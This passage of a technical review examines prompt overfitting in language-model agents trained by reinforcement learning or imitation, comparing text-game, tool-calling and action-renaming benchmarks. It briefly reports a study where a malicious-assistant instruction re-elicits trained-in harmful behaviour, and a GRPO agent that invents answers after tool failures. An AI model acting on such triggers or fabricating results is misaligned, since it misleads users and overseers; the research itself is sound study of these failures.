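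The list of actions in the prompt can also affect the results. An agent that picks at random from five listed actions chooses any given one a fifth of the time, so over many turns it will sometimes succeed by chance. An agent that writes its own commands doesn't have this minimum success rate, so its performance may drop further than these results suggest. Agents may also come to depend on the list. Liu and Sjoqvist, in a student report at Stanford, call this a plausible explanation for an earlier finding that training in BabyAI made agents worse in other environments. The study by Aissi and colleagues can't detect such a dependence because all four formulations contain the list.

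No direct replication appears to have followed since Aissi and colleagues first posted their study in October 2024. The nearest extension is *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* (Kim, Song and colleagues, 2026). Kim, Song and colleagues kept the same template and reworded the goals in ALFWorld, another text-based household game, where every training goal follows one of twelve patterns, such as "put a book in sidetable". Their 6,554 rewordings include polite questions, hints that the side table is missing a book, and synonyms, as in "put a novel in the end table". The agents are Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, trained with PPO, GRPO or one of two newer algorithms, GiGPO and StraTA.

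Every agent did worse on the reworded goals. The 7-billion-parameter agent trained with PPO fell from 86.0 to 49.8 per cent, and the best agent on the original goals, trained with GiGPO, fell from 95.8 to 61.8 per cent. PPO also went from ten points ahead of GRPO on the original goals to one point behind on the reworded ones.

How much of PPO's benefit survived depended on what the rewording changed:

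| 7-billion Qwen2.5 model | Original goals | Reworded, same object names | Reworded, synonyms for objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.2 | 22.5 | 4.4 |
| After PPO | 86.0 | 73.5 | 10.6 |
| Gain | 61.8 | 51.0 | 6.2 |

Over four fifths of the gain carried over to new sentence forms, but only a tenth to new object names. The trained 7-billion-parameter models still knew the synonyms. Given a full list of labels and asked which one a synonym referred to, they answered correctly almost 80 per cent of the time, about as often as before training (guessing would succeed 1.2 per cent of the time). But in the game, they often saw the right object and failed to pick it up. Kim and colleagues added a small program that replaced the synonym with the label of a matching object once the agent had come across one. This raised the PPO agent's success on goals with synonyms from 10.6 to 46.3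 per cent without changing its weights.

Factors other than prompt overfitting could explain part of this result. The untrained model was already very poor with synonyms, and even with a better prompting method it reached only 5.9 per cent, against 54.0 on the original goals. The synonyms also make the game harder even for a perfect reader. An agent that has to find a "novel" and sees a "book" can't be sure that no unopened drawer contains an object labelled "novel". A few of the synonyms are also odd, such as "cackleberry" for an egg. In ScienceWorld, a text game about school science, the pattern was similar but milder. New sentence forms made almost no difference to the trained agents' scores, while synonyms lowered them from 50.9 to 29.9.

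Image generation provides a cleaner example. *PromptRL* (2026) reports that a generator trained by reinforcement learning scored 0.92 on a test of whether images match their descriptions, but 0.81 when another model paraphrased the descriptions. The pretrained generator did as well or better with paraphrases, so the loss arose during training. The effect is therefore not limited to text games, though a generator that produces one picture per prompt has little else in common with an agent.

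*Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) reports a result that seems to go the other way. The paper describes an agent trained by reinforcement learning, with a long, detailed prompt, to carry out computer tasks without using more permissions than necessary. Cutting the prompt to one line lowered the agent's success rate from 97.63 to 97.39 per cent over 1,648 episodes, while the untrained model's fell from 61.65 to 57.95 per cent. But removing instructions is a different test from rewording them. Policy B in the corridor ignores the declaration, so it would do as well without one and fails only when the declaration changes. The terminal agent no longer needs the long prompt, and it may have learned to ignore it.

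## Measurements inside the model

The drops in success show that a policy trained on one prompt formulation depends on that formulation, but they don't show what in the model causes the dependence. To look for the cause, Aissi and colleagues compared the vectors that a model computes from differently worded prompts and estimated how much each part of the prompt contributes to the chosen action. They concluded that the models capture the formulation more than the content. The measurements show strong effects of wording, but these effects existed before training and remained in models that succeeded equally often under all four formulations.

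### Intra and Inter similarity

At each of its layers, a language model represents every token as a vector. Let $z_i^s$ be the vector that stands for a prompt describing state $s$ (an observation and its goal) in formulation $P_i$. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors, with 1 for the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. For a set $\Gamma$ of states taken from games played by the agent trained on $P_0$, Aissi and colleagues define

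$$\text{Intra}(P_i) = \frac{1}{|\Gamma|^2 - |\Gamma|} \sum_{s \neq s'} \cos\big(z_i^{s}, z_i^{s'}\big), \qquad \text{Inter}(P_i, P_j) = \frac{1}{|\Gamma|} \sum_{s} \cos\big(z_i^{s}, z_j^{s}\big).$$

Intra compares the vectors for different states under one formulation, and Inter compares the vectors for the same state under two. Inter would be 1 if the vectors depended only on content, and Intra would be 1 if they depended only on wording.

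Suppose there are two states, A and B, and the vectors have three coordinates:

| State | Under $P_0$ | Under $P_1$ |
|---|---|---|
| A | (9, 2, 1) | (2, 9, 1) |
| B | (9, 2, −1) | (2, 9, −1) |

Every vector has a squared length of 86. Intra is (81 + 4 − 1)/86, or 0.98, for both formulations, and Inter is (18 + 18 + 1)/86, or 0.43.

The real scores in TWC-Medium look much the same:

| Model | Score | Untrained | Trained on $P_0$ | Trained on $P_0$ to $P_3$ |
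|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 78M | Intra | 0.992 | 0.991 | 0.991 |
| | Inter | 0.376 | 0.382 | 0.371 |
| Flan-T5 780M | Intra | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.998 |
| | Inter | 0.469 | 0.458 | 0.470 |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | Intra | 0.995 | 0.994 | 0.997 |
| | Inter | 0.552 | 0.539 | 0.501 |

Aissi and colleagues describe Inter as consistently below 0.5, but all three GPT-Neo values are above it.

They also mapped the vectors in two dimensions with UMAP, which tries to keep neighbouring vectors close together. For GPT-Neo, they mapped 100 states, each in four formulations. The points form one cluster per formulation, with no overlap, before training and after training on $P_0$. Training on all four formulations does not merge the clusters. The clusters are even more clearly separated for the 78-million-parameter model in BabyAI-Text.

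### Clustering before and after training

Training on $P_0$ changed Inter by at most 0.013 in any of the three models, so reinforcement learning did not create the clusters. The 780-million-parameter model also had the clusters before training, when its success rate was about the same under every formulation, though some of those successes may have been guesses.

The models trained on all four formulations are better evidence because they play well. Their success rates in TWC-Medium no longer differ significantly between formulations, yet Inter is almost unchanged in the Flan-T5 models and lower in GPT-Neo. Clustering by formulation alone therefore does not make an agent fail when the wording changes.

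The example with states A and B shows how this can happen. The first two coordinates reflect the formulation, and the third distinguishes the states. Suppose one action is right in A and another in B, and the log-odds between them are a weighted sum of the coordinates. If the weights start at zero and the agent learns equally from both states under $P_0$, the updates cancel in the first two coordinates, so the weights change only in the direction (0, 0, 2). The agent then improves equally under $P_0$ and $P_1$, although the vectors for the two formulations form distant clusters.

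If the signs of the third coordinate are swapped under $P_1$, A becomes (2, 9, −1) and B becomes (2, 9, 1). Intra is still 0.98 and Inter falls only from 0.43 to 0.41, but the same training now makes the agent choose the wrong action in both states under $P_1$. The scores are nearly the same for complete transfer and complete reversal because the large coordinates that carry no information about the state dominate both scores.

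Comparing different states under different formulations would also help. In the first version of the example, this gives 0.41, slightly below the 0.43 for matching states. In the second version, the value for different states is the higher one. Aissi and colleagues do not report this baseline. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) uses a similar baseline for models of program code, the mean cosine of 10,000 random pairs at each layer, because the raw cosine is unreliable there, according to the paper.

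If distance between vectors caused the failures, success should also fall most under the formulation farthest from the training prompt. In the 78-million-parameter model trained on $P_0$, the similarity to $P_0$ is 0.31 for $P_2$ (tags), 0.39 for $P_1$ (reordered blocks) and 0.45 for $P_3$ (prose). But Aissi and colleagues highlight a drop of over 30 per cent in TWC-Medium that occurred under $P_3$, the closest of the three. They do not say which model had this drop, and three formulations are too few to establish a correlation, but the pattern does not support their explanation.

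Larger and newer models also perform well while their vectors form separate clusters. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Schema via Language Representation as the Next Frontier*, gave Qwen3-32B the same logic-circuit problems in 15 notations. The model had to count the outputs that would change if one input flipped. Its final-layer vectors grouped by notation, as the GPT-Neo vectors group by formulation. Accuracy was 100 per cent with Boolean expressions, 95 per cent with a plan that lists the gates layer by layer, and 12.5 per cent with a trace of the signals. The model had no extra training on any one notation, so the differences are an example of prompt sensitivity.

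Wording can also change which components a model uses. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traces the components a model uses to complete a sentence with the correct one of two names. In GPT-2 Small, the traces group mainly by the order of the names. In Pythia-160M they group by the finer wording of the sentence, and in Gemma neither explains the grouping. A change in components is more directly related to behaviour than a distance between vectors, but different components can still produce the same answer.

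### The choice of vector

The trained agents could not succeed in over 90 per cent of games without using the state, so an Intra of 0.99 does not mean that the state has little effect on the model. High cosines between unrelated texts are common in transformers, the type of network used in all these models. According to *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* (2026), their hidden vectors share a large common component, and two random ones from the same layer often have a cosine above 0.5. *Assessing the Impact of Anisotropy in Neural Representations of Speech* (2025) cites the same finding for T5, the family to which Flan-T5 belongs, and attributes part of the effect to a few dimensions with very large values.

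The size of the effect varies between models. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) found an average cosine similarity between different prompts of about 0.2 in Llama and Mistral models and 0.8 in a Pythia model. A component common to all text can't fully explain the pattern in the text games, because it would raise Inter as well as Intra. The vectors do separate by prompt formulation, but Intra does not measure how much content they retain.

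The separation may partly come from the choice of token. Aissi and colleagues do not specify which token's vector they compare, but they use the same symbol $z$ in their consistency penalty, where for Flan-T5 it is the encoder's output for the first token of the prompt. In TWC-Medium, every $P_0$ prompt starts with "Possible", every $P_1$ prompt with "Goal" and every $P_3$ prompt with "Welcome". In Flan-T5's encoder, the first token's vector depends on the token itself as well as on the rest of the prompt. If the scores use this vector, much of the clustering could come from the opening word.

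The low similarity between $P_0$ and $P_1$ also suggests that the vectors are not averages over all tokens. The two prompts contain nearly the same words in a different order, so their averages would probably be more similar. For GPT-Neo, the vector cannot come from the first token. GPT-Neo processes text from left to right, so the first token's vector cannot depend on the state, and Intra would be exactly 1.

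Averaging vectors over tokens can inflate their cosine similarity. *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* proves that, under a simple model of the vectors, the cosine between averages rises with the length of the texts, regardless of their content. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) found that in left-to-right models the cosine was close to 1.000 for essentially any pair of words, because one early token with huge values dominated the average.

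*Facts in Stats* (2025) finds the opposite of Aissi and colleagues, but measures at a different token. In transformers trained on sequences that place a fact inside one of several templates, the hidden vectors cluster more by fact than by template, and the template clusters weaken further as the number of training templates grows. The choice of token may explain the different results, since the paper measures at the position of the fact, where one would expect the fact to matter most, while the layout should matter most at the first word. Training a pretrained model on four formulations may also provide too little variety, or come too late, to have the same effect.

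How much the hidden states vary with the prompt also depends on the layer. *Exploring How LLMs Capture and Represent Domain-Specific Knowledge* (2025) tested Phi-3-mini under several prompt templates and found that its hidden states varied with the template up to about layer 16 and were stable after that. Yang and colleagues, by contrast, found separate clusters for different notations in the last of Qwen3-32B's 64 layers, though their notations differ far more than ordinary templates do.

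The detailed figures that Aissi and colleagues give for the 780-million-parameter model also contain an error. All seven entries after training on $P_0$ and all seven after training with the consistency penalty are identical to those of the 78-million-parameter model. The repeated Inter values for training on $P_0$ average 0.382, but the main results give 0.458. The untrained entries do match the main results, and they show a difference that the average does not. Similarity to $P_0$ is about 0.62 for both $P_1$ and $P_3$ but only 0.165 for $P_2$.

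### Testing similarity prompt by prompt

The vectors may still help predict which prompts bring out trained behaviour. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, tested this on Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters. They trained the models on recorded examples of harmful advice, with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant." before every example. After training, the 7-billion-parameter models gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 1.2 per cent of the time without the instruction and 48.1 per cent of the time with it.

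They then tried many other instructions and measured how often each brought the behaviour back. For each instruction, they also measured how similar the vector at the last token of the prompt was to the average vector of the training examples. The two measures ranked the instructions in a similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger one (1 would be perfect agreement). Text similarity, measured with a separate embedding model, correlated less strongly with how often the behaviour returned, at 0.67 and 0.51. In a second experiment, in which models learned to answer in capital letters, the correlations for vector similarity were 0.90 and 0.92, while text similarity had a weak negative correlation.

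This design compares prompts within one trained model, so a high similarity common to all prompts cannot produce the correlation. It also measures similarity at the last token, after the whole prompt, where the model is about to answer. But Kwon and colleagues note that the correlation does not establish that the similarity causes the behaviour. They also used supervised fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning, and studied broad habits rather than choices that depend on the state of a game. Aissi and colleagues also use the vectors in a penalty that raises Inter above 0.8, which tests causation more directly because it changes the vectors during training.

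### Saliency scores for parts of the prompt

To find out which parts of the prompt affect the choice of action, Aissi and colleagues used integrated gradients. The method starts from a baseline input that carries no information and moves in a straight line to the real one. Let $F$ be the probability of the agent's most likely action, $x_k$ one input number and $x'_k$ its baseline value. The score of that number is

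$$(x_k - x'_k)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + t(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_k}\,dt.$$

The scores add up to the difference in $F$ between the prompt and the baseline. For example, if the action has probability 0.1 on the baseline and 0.7 on the prompt, the method divides 0.6 among the tokens. Aissi and colleagues combined the token scores into four scores, one each for the possible actions, goal, observation and inventory.

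In the untrained 78-million-parameter model, the inventory had the highest saliency score under $P_1$, and the list of actions had the highest under $P_0$ and $P_2$. Aissi and colleagues attribute the similarity between $P_0$ and $P_2$ to the shared order of their parts. After training on $P_0$, the goal scored above the actions under $P_0$, but scores still differed between formulations. They also differed after training on all four formulations, although success rates were then even. As with the clusters, uneven saliency existed before training and does not by itself make the agent fail.

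The scores may not reflect how the model uses the prompt. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) sets two conditions for a faithful score. The score must predict what happens when someone alters the input, and the model must have learned to handle the altered inputs. Integrated gradients has trouble meeting the second condition, because most points between the baseline and the prompt don't correspond to any text. *ICE* (2026) tested the first condition by deleting words in tasks such as judging the sentiment of a review. In 18 of 56 English settings, the scores did worse than chance. Most of these failures involved gradient methods, which gave the highest scores to function words at the start of a sentence.

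Two choices by Aissi and colleagues add to the doubt. They removed the highest-scoring 5 per cent of tokens in each part of the prompt to get rid of irrelevant ones, but the removed tokens may include the object name that determines the choice of action. They also computed the scores for whichever action was most likely, so if that action changes with the prompt formulation, the scores can change even if the model processes both prompts in the same way.

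When saliency scores shift after small changes to the input, researchers sometimes treat the shift as a fault of the method. The survey *Towards Transparent AI* (2025) lists stability under such changes among the tests of faithfulness. The uneven scores across prompt formulations could therefore reflect the model, the method or both. One could measure the model's use of the goal without gradients by changing only the goal in each formulation and recording how the action probabilities respond.

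## Renaming actions and altering tool descriptions in agent benchmarks

Another way to find out what a trained agent depends on is to change one part of its interface and see whether it still succeeds. This requires no access to the model's vectors, so it also works for commercial models. *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) renamed the actions in 16 existing environments. Agents trained in those environments often did much worse after the change, and some lost over 90% of their score. All of these agents had learned by imitating recorded episodes, without reinforcement learning. Two other sets of tests include agents trained by reinforcement learning, and how much their scores drop depends heavily on which part of the interface changes.

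### Renaming actions with PIPE

Gu and colleagues' PIPE (Perturb Interface Protocol for Evaluation) is a software layer between the agent and the environment that replaces the action names in the text the agent reads. When the agent uses a new name, PIPE translates it back before passing the call on, so the environment, tasks and scoring stay the same. If the agent uses an old name, it gets an error message such as "Invalid Action: click. Use press instead."

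PIPE has two versions of this rewrite. The synonym version replaces "search" with "find" and "click" with "press", for example. Several reviewers checked that the synonyms keep the meaning, though some are unusual, such as "unseal" for "open". The symbol version uses meaningless names (z1, z2 and so on), so the agent has to learn what each action does from the descriptions.

The environments come from two benchmarks, AgentBench and AgentGym. WebShop and ALFWorld appear in both, but PIPE does not always rename the same things in each version. For example, it renames 13 household commands in AgentGym's ALFWorld, but in AgentBench's version it renames only the labels for the agent's reasoning and action, from "THOUGHT" and "ACTION" to "THINK" and "MOVE".

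If $s_0$ is the score with the original names, $s_1$ the score with synonyms and $s_2$ the score with symbols, the score difference is

$$\Delta = \frac{s_1 + s_2}{2} - s_0.$$

A negative $\Delta$ means the agent does worse after renaming. Gu and colleagues also define the difference with the opposite sign, but their result tables use the version above.

### Agents before and after imitation training

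AgentLM is a family of Llama 2 models trained on recorded episodes from AgentBench's environments. These are the scores on AgentBench's WebShop, where "search" and "click" become "query" and "select" in the synonym version:

| Agent | Original | Synonyms | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentLM-7B | 55.2 | 1.25 | 2.4 |
| AgentLM-14B | 61.2 | 4.44 | 3.08 |
| AgentLM-70B | 50.2 | 2.33 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 46 | 56.4 | 50.5 |
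| GPT-4o-mini | 48.3 | 44.3 | 38.3 |
| GPT-5-mini | 36.2 | 34.2 | 1.25 |

For AgentLM-14B, $\Delta$ is 3.76 − 61.2, or −57.44. (Other tables call this model 13B, which is the size of the Llama 2 model.)

GPT-5-mini handles synonyms but fails badly with symbols, even though Gu and colleagues did not train it on these recordings. Failing with symbols therefore does not show that an agent has memorised the names in its training recordings. The rewritten task is still solvable, since the other two OpenAI models handled the same symbols. The synonym scores are better evidence that AgentLM depends on the old names. But Gu and colleagues did not test Llama 2 itself, so the table does not show how much of the drop came from training.

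Their AgentGym experiments do include that comparison. They trained Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models on AgentGym's recordings and tested each model before and after. These are the scores of Qwen3-14B:

| Environment | Stage | Original | Synonyms | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Before training | 50.5 | 49 | 45 |
| | After training | 55 | 44 | 36 |
| ScienceWorld | Before training | 54.6 | 51.2 | 50.3 |
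| | After training | 81.2 | 65.5 | 54.5 |
| WebShop | Before training | 9.6 | 9.4 | 9.7 |
| | After training | 88.9 | 84.0 | 81.8 |

In ALFWorld, training raised the score with the original action names but lowered it with new ones. With 200 games per score, losses of 5 and 9 points could be chance, but Qwen3-8B lost 10.5 points with synonyms and 14.5 with symbols. In ScienceWorld, training raised the score by 27 points with the original names, 14 with synonyms and 4 with symbols. In WebShop, over 90 per cent of the gain remained with both synonyms and symbols.

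WebShop therefore produced both the worst collapse and the best transfer. The amount of training data may explain this, since AgentGym has 3,930 recorded WebShop episodes and AgentLM's training set has 351. Gu and colleagues suggest that agents with few tools and many recordings learn what the tools do, while agents with many tools and few recordings memorise their names. But the models differ too, since Qwen3 is much newer than Llama 2. Gu and colleagues' explanation also fails within AgentBench. WebShop has two actions and the knowledge-graph task has seven, with a similar number of recordings, but AgentLM-14B lost 57 points on WebShop and only 5 on the knowledge-graph task.

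Some agents kept using the old action names despite the error messages. In ScienceWorld, the trained Gemma3-4B used them 13 to 14 times per task, while the untrained model hardly ever did. This may not explain every drop in score. When symbols replaced the action names in ALFWorld, Qwen3-14B used the old names only 0.28 times per game, yet it scored 19 points below its original result. If it repeated old names when it got stuck, as other agents did in the published examples, then it used them in only a small share of games, and other mistakes must account for part of the drop.

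Untrained models also kept using one old name. In AgentGym's database task, PIPE renames the "sql" label at the start of a code block, but GPT-4o-mini still wrote the old label about once per task, probably because its ordinary training data contains many such code blocks.

### Interface Reliance

Gu and colleagues also measured which name an agent prefers when both work. The prompt lists the original name and the synonym for every action and describes them as equivalent. In task $k$, let $m_k$ be the number of calls with original names and $n_k$ the number with synonyms. Each task gets a ratio $r_k$, and Interface Reliance is the geometric mean of the ratios over all $K$ tasks:

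$$r_k = \frac{m_k + \alpha}{n_k + \alpha}, \qquad \text{IR} = \big(r_1 r_2 \cdots r_K\big)^{1/K}.$$

The constant $\alpha$, usually 1, prevents division by zero, and the geometric mean limits the influence of extreme tasks. For example, in some BabyAI tasks GPT-3.5 made one call with a synonym and none with an original name, which gives a ratio of 1/2. In others it made 20 calls with original names and none with synonyms, for a ratio of 21. The ordinary average of these two ratios is 10.75, but their geometric mean is 3.2.

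To correct for a preference for whichever name comes first, Gu and colleagues run every task twice, with the names in opposite orders. They describe two ways of combining the runs, which can give quite different results. If the counts above came from two runs of the same task, averaging the counts before taking their ratio would give 11/1.5, or 7.3, while taking the geometric mean of the two runs' ratios would give 3.2.

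Imitation training often increased reliance. In ScienceWorld, reliance rose from 0.79 to 3.94 for Qwen3-14B and from 0.88 to 7.69 for Gemma3-4B. The highest value was 15.5, for AgentLM-13B on AgentBench's ALFWorld.

The reliance value also depends on how many calls the agent makes. With $\alpha$ set to 0.5, 1 and 2, AgentLM-13B's values are 29.81, 15.50 and 8.34. An agent that used the old label about 14.5 times per task and never used the new one would get almost exactly these values. If its episodes were twice as long, its reliance value would nearly double with no change in preference.

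A value of 1 is also ambiguous. It can come from an agent that uses both names equally, one that always takes the name listed first, or one that makes no valid call under either name. AgentLM-13B has a value of 1.00 on WebShop, where renaming lowered its score by 57 points. Interface Reliance therefore cannot replace a test in which the old names stop working.

Gu and colleagues also tracked reliance during training by testing Qwen3-8B after each of eight passes over AgentLM's recordings. In the database environment, the original score first rose while the scores with new names fell and reliance increased. Later, the scores with new names recovered and reliance fell slightly. The recovery was weaker in the operating-system environment and occurred mainly with symbols. In ScienceWorld, the gap between the original score and the scores with new names lasted through all eight passes for both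 Qwen3-8B and Gemma3-4B, and reliance stayed high. A developer who stops training when the original score looks good may therefore choose a model when its reliance is highest, but training longer does not reliably remove that reliance.

### Losses by type of change in AgentRobustBench

In *AgentRobustBench*, Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of changes on tasks that require a single tool call. They altered 199 requests from five existing benchmarks in 22 ways, which produced 3,522 further test items. They tested 21 models, including OpenAI's o4-mini and open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They trained two of the 21 themselves on altered data.

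| What changes | Number of changes | Usual loss in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Text: spelling mistakes in the request, or rewording of the request, tool description or parameter description | 4 | under 5 |
| Choice of tools: an extra tool with the same name, or a similar but wrong tool | 6 | 10 to 20 |
| Tool metadata: misleading descriptions or names that affect the choice between similar tools | 6 | about 40 |
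| Execution: the first call returns an error, such as a timeout | 6 | about 30 |

A loss of 40 points is severe because the models solve only 52 to 78 per cent of the original items. One model fell from 63.8 to 18.8 per cent when the metadata was misleading.

The estimated effect of rewording is small but uncertain for any one model. The stated margins are about seven points either way, so many of the results are compatible with a true loss of ten points. The average loss across all 21 models is 2.7 points, but they all answered the same 199 requests, so averaging across models doesn't remove the error that comes from the choice of requests.

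The losses for the choice of tools and the metadata also compare scores on different sets of requests. The original score includes requests from ToolEyes, one of the source benchmarks, but the altered items exclude them because ToolEyes tasks don't suit these changes. Based on the published totals, ToolEyes appears to supply about 70 of the 199 requests. The reported losses are too large if those requests are easier than the rest, and too small if they are harder.

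The benchmark also includes ToolRL, a set of models trained with GRPO to call tools, and the models from which their training started. Subtracting the reported losses from the original scores gives these success rates in per cent:

| Model | Original items | Reworded or misspelt text | Misleading metadata | After a runtime error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 57.3 | 53.3 | 16.8 | 36.8 |
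| with ToolRL | 70.4 | 67.1 | 22.3 | 32.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 60.8 | 59.4 | 16.2 | 37.1 |
| with ToolRL | 63.8 | 61.8 | 18.8 | 32.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 51.8 | 50.9 | 14.6 | 34.4 |
| with ToolRL | 62.8 | 60.3 | 16.5 | 33.2 |

Reinforcement learning improved performance about as much on reworded text as on the original, so these models show no sign of overfitting to the wording of requests. The models failed when given misleading metadata, both before and after training. After a runtime error, the trained models did slightly worse than the untrained ones.

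The scoring may exaggerate that last problem. The model gets credit only if it makes the correct call on its next turn, even after an authorisation error. Telling the user about the error would often be sensible, but it counts as a failure. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained with ToolRL wrote a message without calling a tool in 47 per cent of its failures after errors.

Larger models trained by reinforcement learning have no consistent advantage over their Qwen3 counterparts. The 8-billion-parameter versions of MUA-RL and LoopTool scored 47.9 and 47.6 per cent on the altered items overall, compared with 44.8 for Qwen3-8B. At 14 billion parameters, MUA-RL scored 47.0 per cent, below Qwen3's 52.9.

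### Which changes preserve the task

A lower score after a change indicates prompt overfitting only if the change preserves the task. A paraphrase preserves the task because it changes only the text that describes the state or the goal. PIPE replaces the names in the set of actions $A$ with synonyms, but each synonym stands for exactly one old action and has the same effect, so an agent that reads the new prompt can follow the same plan as before.

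An extra tool with a duplicate name enlarges $A$ and can leave it unclear which tool the agent should call. Misleading metadata makes the agent weigh a tempting name against the cost or speed given in a description. A runtime error changes the transition function $T$, which determines what happens after an action. All three make the task harder, and untrained models lose accuracy too. Qwen2.5-3B lost 45 points to misleading metadata both without tool training and after ToolRL.

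Giving actions meaningless names preserves the task if the descriptions still explain every action. In most of PIPE's environments, the untrained models' scores changed little on average, which suggests that the rewritten tasks were not much harder. But in TextCraft, a crafting game, the symbol version also replaced ordinary words in the instructions. One instruction becomes "look-up the game z2 by z2", where z2 stands for "inventory". The agent has to guess what this means, so the change removes information. The untrained Gemma3-4B's score fell from 42 to 24 per cent, though Qwen3-14B's rose from 75 to 81.

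Spelling mistakes and irrelevant text are borderline cases. They usually leave the necessary information in place, but they make it harder to find.

### Tests on agents with a known training interface

Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer questions about places in Beijing, such as the distance between two places or the price of a ticket. The agent has 12 tools and needs one to six steps to answer a question. Random strings replace the names and phone numbers, so the agent can't answer from memory. They trained one version with supervised fine-tuning and another with GRPO, both on 6,050 tasks, and tested both on 880 tasks about other places.

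The tests fall into four tiers. The first changes the requests, the tool names or the format of a call. The second changes the results that tools return, for example by replacing an answer with an error or an instruction to use another tool. The third changes calculation rules and the order in which tools depend on each other. The fourth contains tasks with no solution and moves the whole interface to medical services. Most changes in the first tier preserve the task, while many in the higher tiers require different actions.

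The table shows success rates at the end of training. For the three tests that alter a tool's name or function, each rate is the average of three experiments, each altering one tool.

| Test | Untrained | SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original interface | 29.3 | 82.3 | 91.4 |
| Request reworded | 20.9 | 78.3 | 74.8 |
| Request padded with irrelevant text | 14.0 | 75.2 | 61.0 |
| Different keyword for the arguments | 31.8 | 81.6 | 92.4 |
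| Tool renamed with synonyms | 27.2 | 78.5 | 90.3 |
| Tool given a random name | 22.4 | 65.2 | 86.0 |
| Old name given a different function | 20.8 | 49.8 | 68.7 |
| Tool dependencies reversed | 20.2 | 39.7 | 43.6 |
| Medical services | 26.8 | 59.2 | 87.8 |

The GRPO agent handled synonyms and random names well but had more trouble when an existing tool name was given a new function. In that test, the ticket-price tool's description restricted it to service fees, and a tool with a new name calculated the ticket price. As in the corridor game, giving a familiar name a new meaning hurt performance more than using an unfamiliar name, and this held for both trained agents.

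Average success rates understate the effect of altering a tool because many tasks don't use it. When Lv and colleagues changed the function of the distance tool, the GRPO agent's overall success fell from 91.4 to 68.2 per cent. Distance questions make up about 28 per cent of the data, so the agent probably failed most of them.

Rewording the request had the opposite pattern. The model trained with GRPO lost 17 points, while the one trained with supervised fine-tuning lost only 4. When the request was padded, the GRPO model lost 30 points and the fine-tuned model lost 7. Whether GRPO made the model more sensitive depends on the measure. The untrained model lost 8 points to rewording and 15 to padding, so GRPO roughly doubled the losses in percentage points. As a share of the original score, however, the losses fell from 29 to 18 per cent for rewording and from 52 to 33 per cent for padding.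 Most of the improvement from GRPO carried over to the altered requests, as it did in the tool-calling experiments of Tajdini and colleagues.

Some of the rewordings also make the request harder to interpret. One example asks for the "meter gap" between a pair of coordinates and "ovxfhwlk", without the original request's labels identifying the coordinates as a location and "ovxfhwlk" as a name. Lv and colleagues also allow vague references and omitted entities. The padded example keeps all the necessary information but surrounds it with a long, polite account of finding a phone number in old notes.

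In the higher tiers, both agents failed more than half of the tasks when the dependencies between tools were reversed. They also rarely refused tasks that had no solution. After a fatal error, the GRPO agent often acknowledged that the tool was unavailable and then invented an answer. Every training task had an answer, so the reward never favoured stopping. This limitation comes from the training tasks and would remain even if the agent could handle every wording of the prompt.

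### Why rewording costs more in some tests than in others

Rewording and spelling mistakes lowered scores by less than 5 points in AgentRobustBench, but rewording lowered the score of Lv and colleagues' GRPO agent by 17 points. Kim and colleagues' PPO agent lost 36 points when the goals in its household game were reworded. Aissi and colleagues found drops of over 30 per cent with different prompt layouts.

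Model size explains little of this. The 1.5-billion-parameter models in AgentRobustBench lost only 3 to 4 points, about as much as the 32-billion-parameter ones, and Kim and colleagues' agent had 7 billion parameters. However, some models in the text games had only 78 million parameters, and models that small may be especially sensitive.

The number of decisions per task probably matters more. AgentRobustBench scores one tool call for a reworded request, but an agent in a game may need ten correct actions in a row. If rewording lowers its chance of choosing correctly at each step from 99 to 96 per cent, and one mistake ends the game, its success rate falls from 90 to 66 per cent. The loss would be smaller if the agent could correct mistakes, but small losses at each step can still add up over an episode.

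The tests also differ in what they reword. The requests in ToolRL's training data vary from one example to the next, so the model has to handle many phrasings. AgentRobustBench rewords the request and the tool descriptions, and runs each model in the mode that matches its training. Aissi and colleagues used one prompt template in every training episode of their text games, then changed that template in the test. Kim and colleagues trained their agent on only twelve goal patterns. A small loss of performance on AgentRobustBench therefore does not show that an agent would cope with a different prompt template.

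An agent does not always come to depend on a part of the prompt that stays the same throughout training. Qwen3-14B saw the same WebShop action names in every recording and still kept most of its improvement when PIPE renamed them. Varying the requests in training does not always prevent such dependence. Lv and colleagues used a language model to phrase their training requests, and padding the requests still lowered their GRPO agent's score by 30 points. But all of those training requests concerned the same 12 tools, and the padded ones were probably much longer than anything the agent had seen in training.

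## Reinforcement learning, supervised training and the role of the fixed prompt

The text-game agents came to depend on their prompt during reinforcement learning, while Gu and colleagues' agents came to depend on action names by imitating recordings. Testing whether the training method matters requires training the same model both ways on the same prompt. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) did this and found that supervised fine-tuning led the model to memorize its training data, while reinforcement learning led it to generalize. Later experiments suggest that much of this difference came from the imitation data, which kept the prompt fixed and often left out the reasoning behind each answer.

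### The same model trained by imitation and by reinforcement

Chu and colleagues used two tasks, each with a text version and a version with images. In GeneralPoints, the model gets four playing cards and has to write an equation that uses each card's number once and equals 24. The prompt sets the jack, queen and king to 10 in training, and to 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In V-IRL, the model follows written directions through real streets. It turns by naming one of eight compass directions in training, but in the test it has to use "left", "right", "slightly left" and "slightly right".

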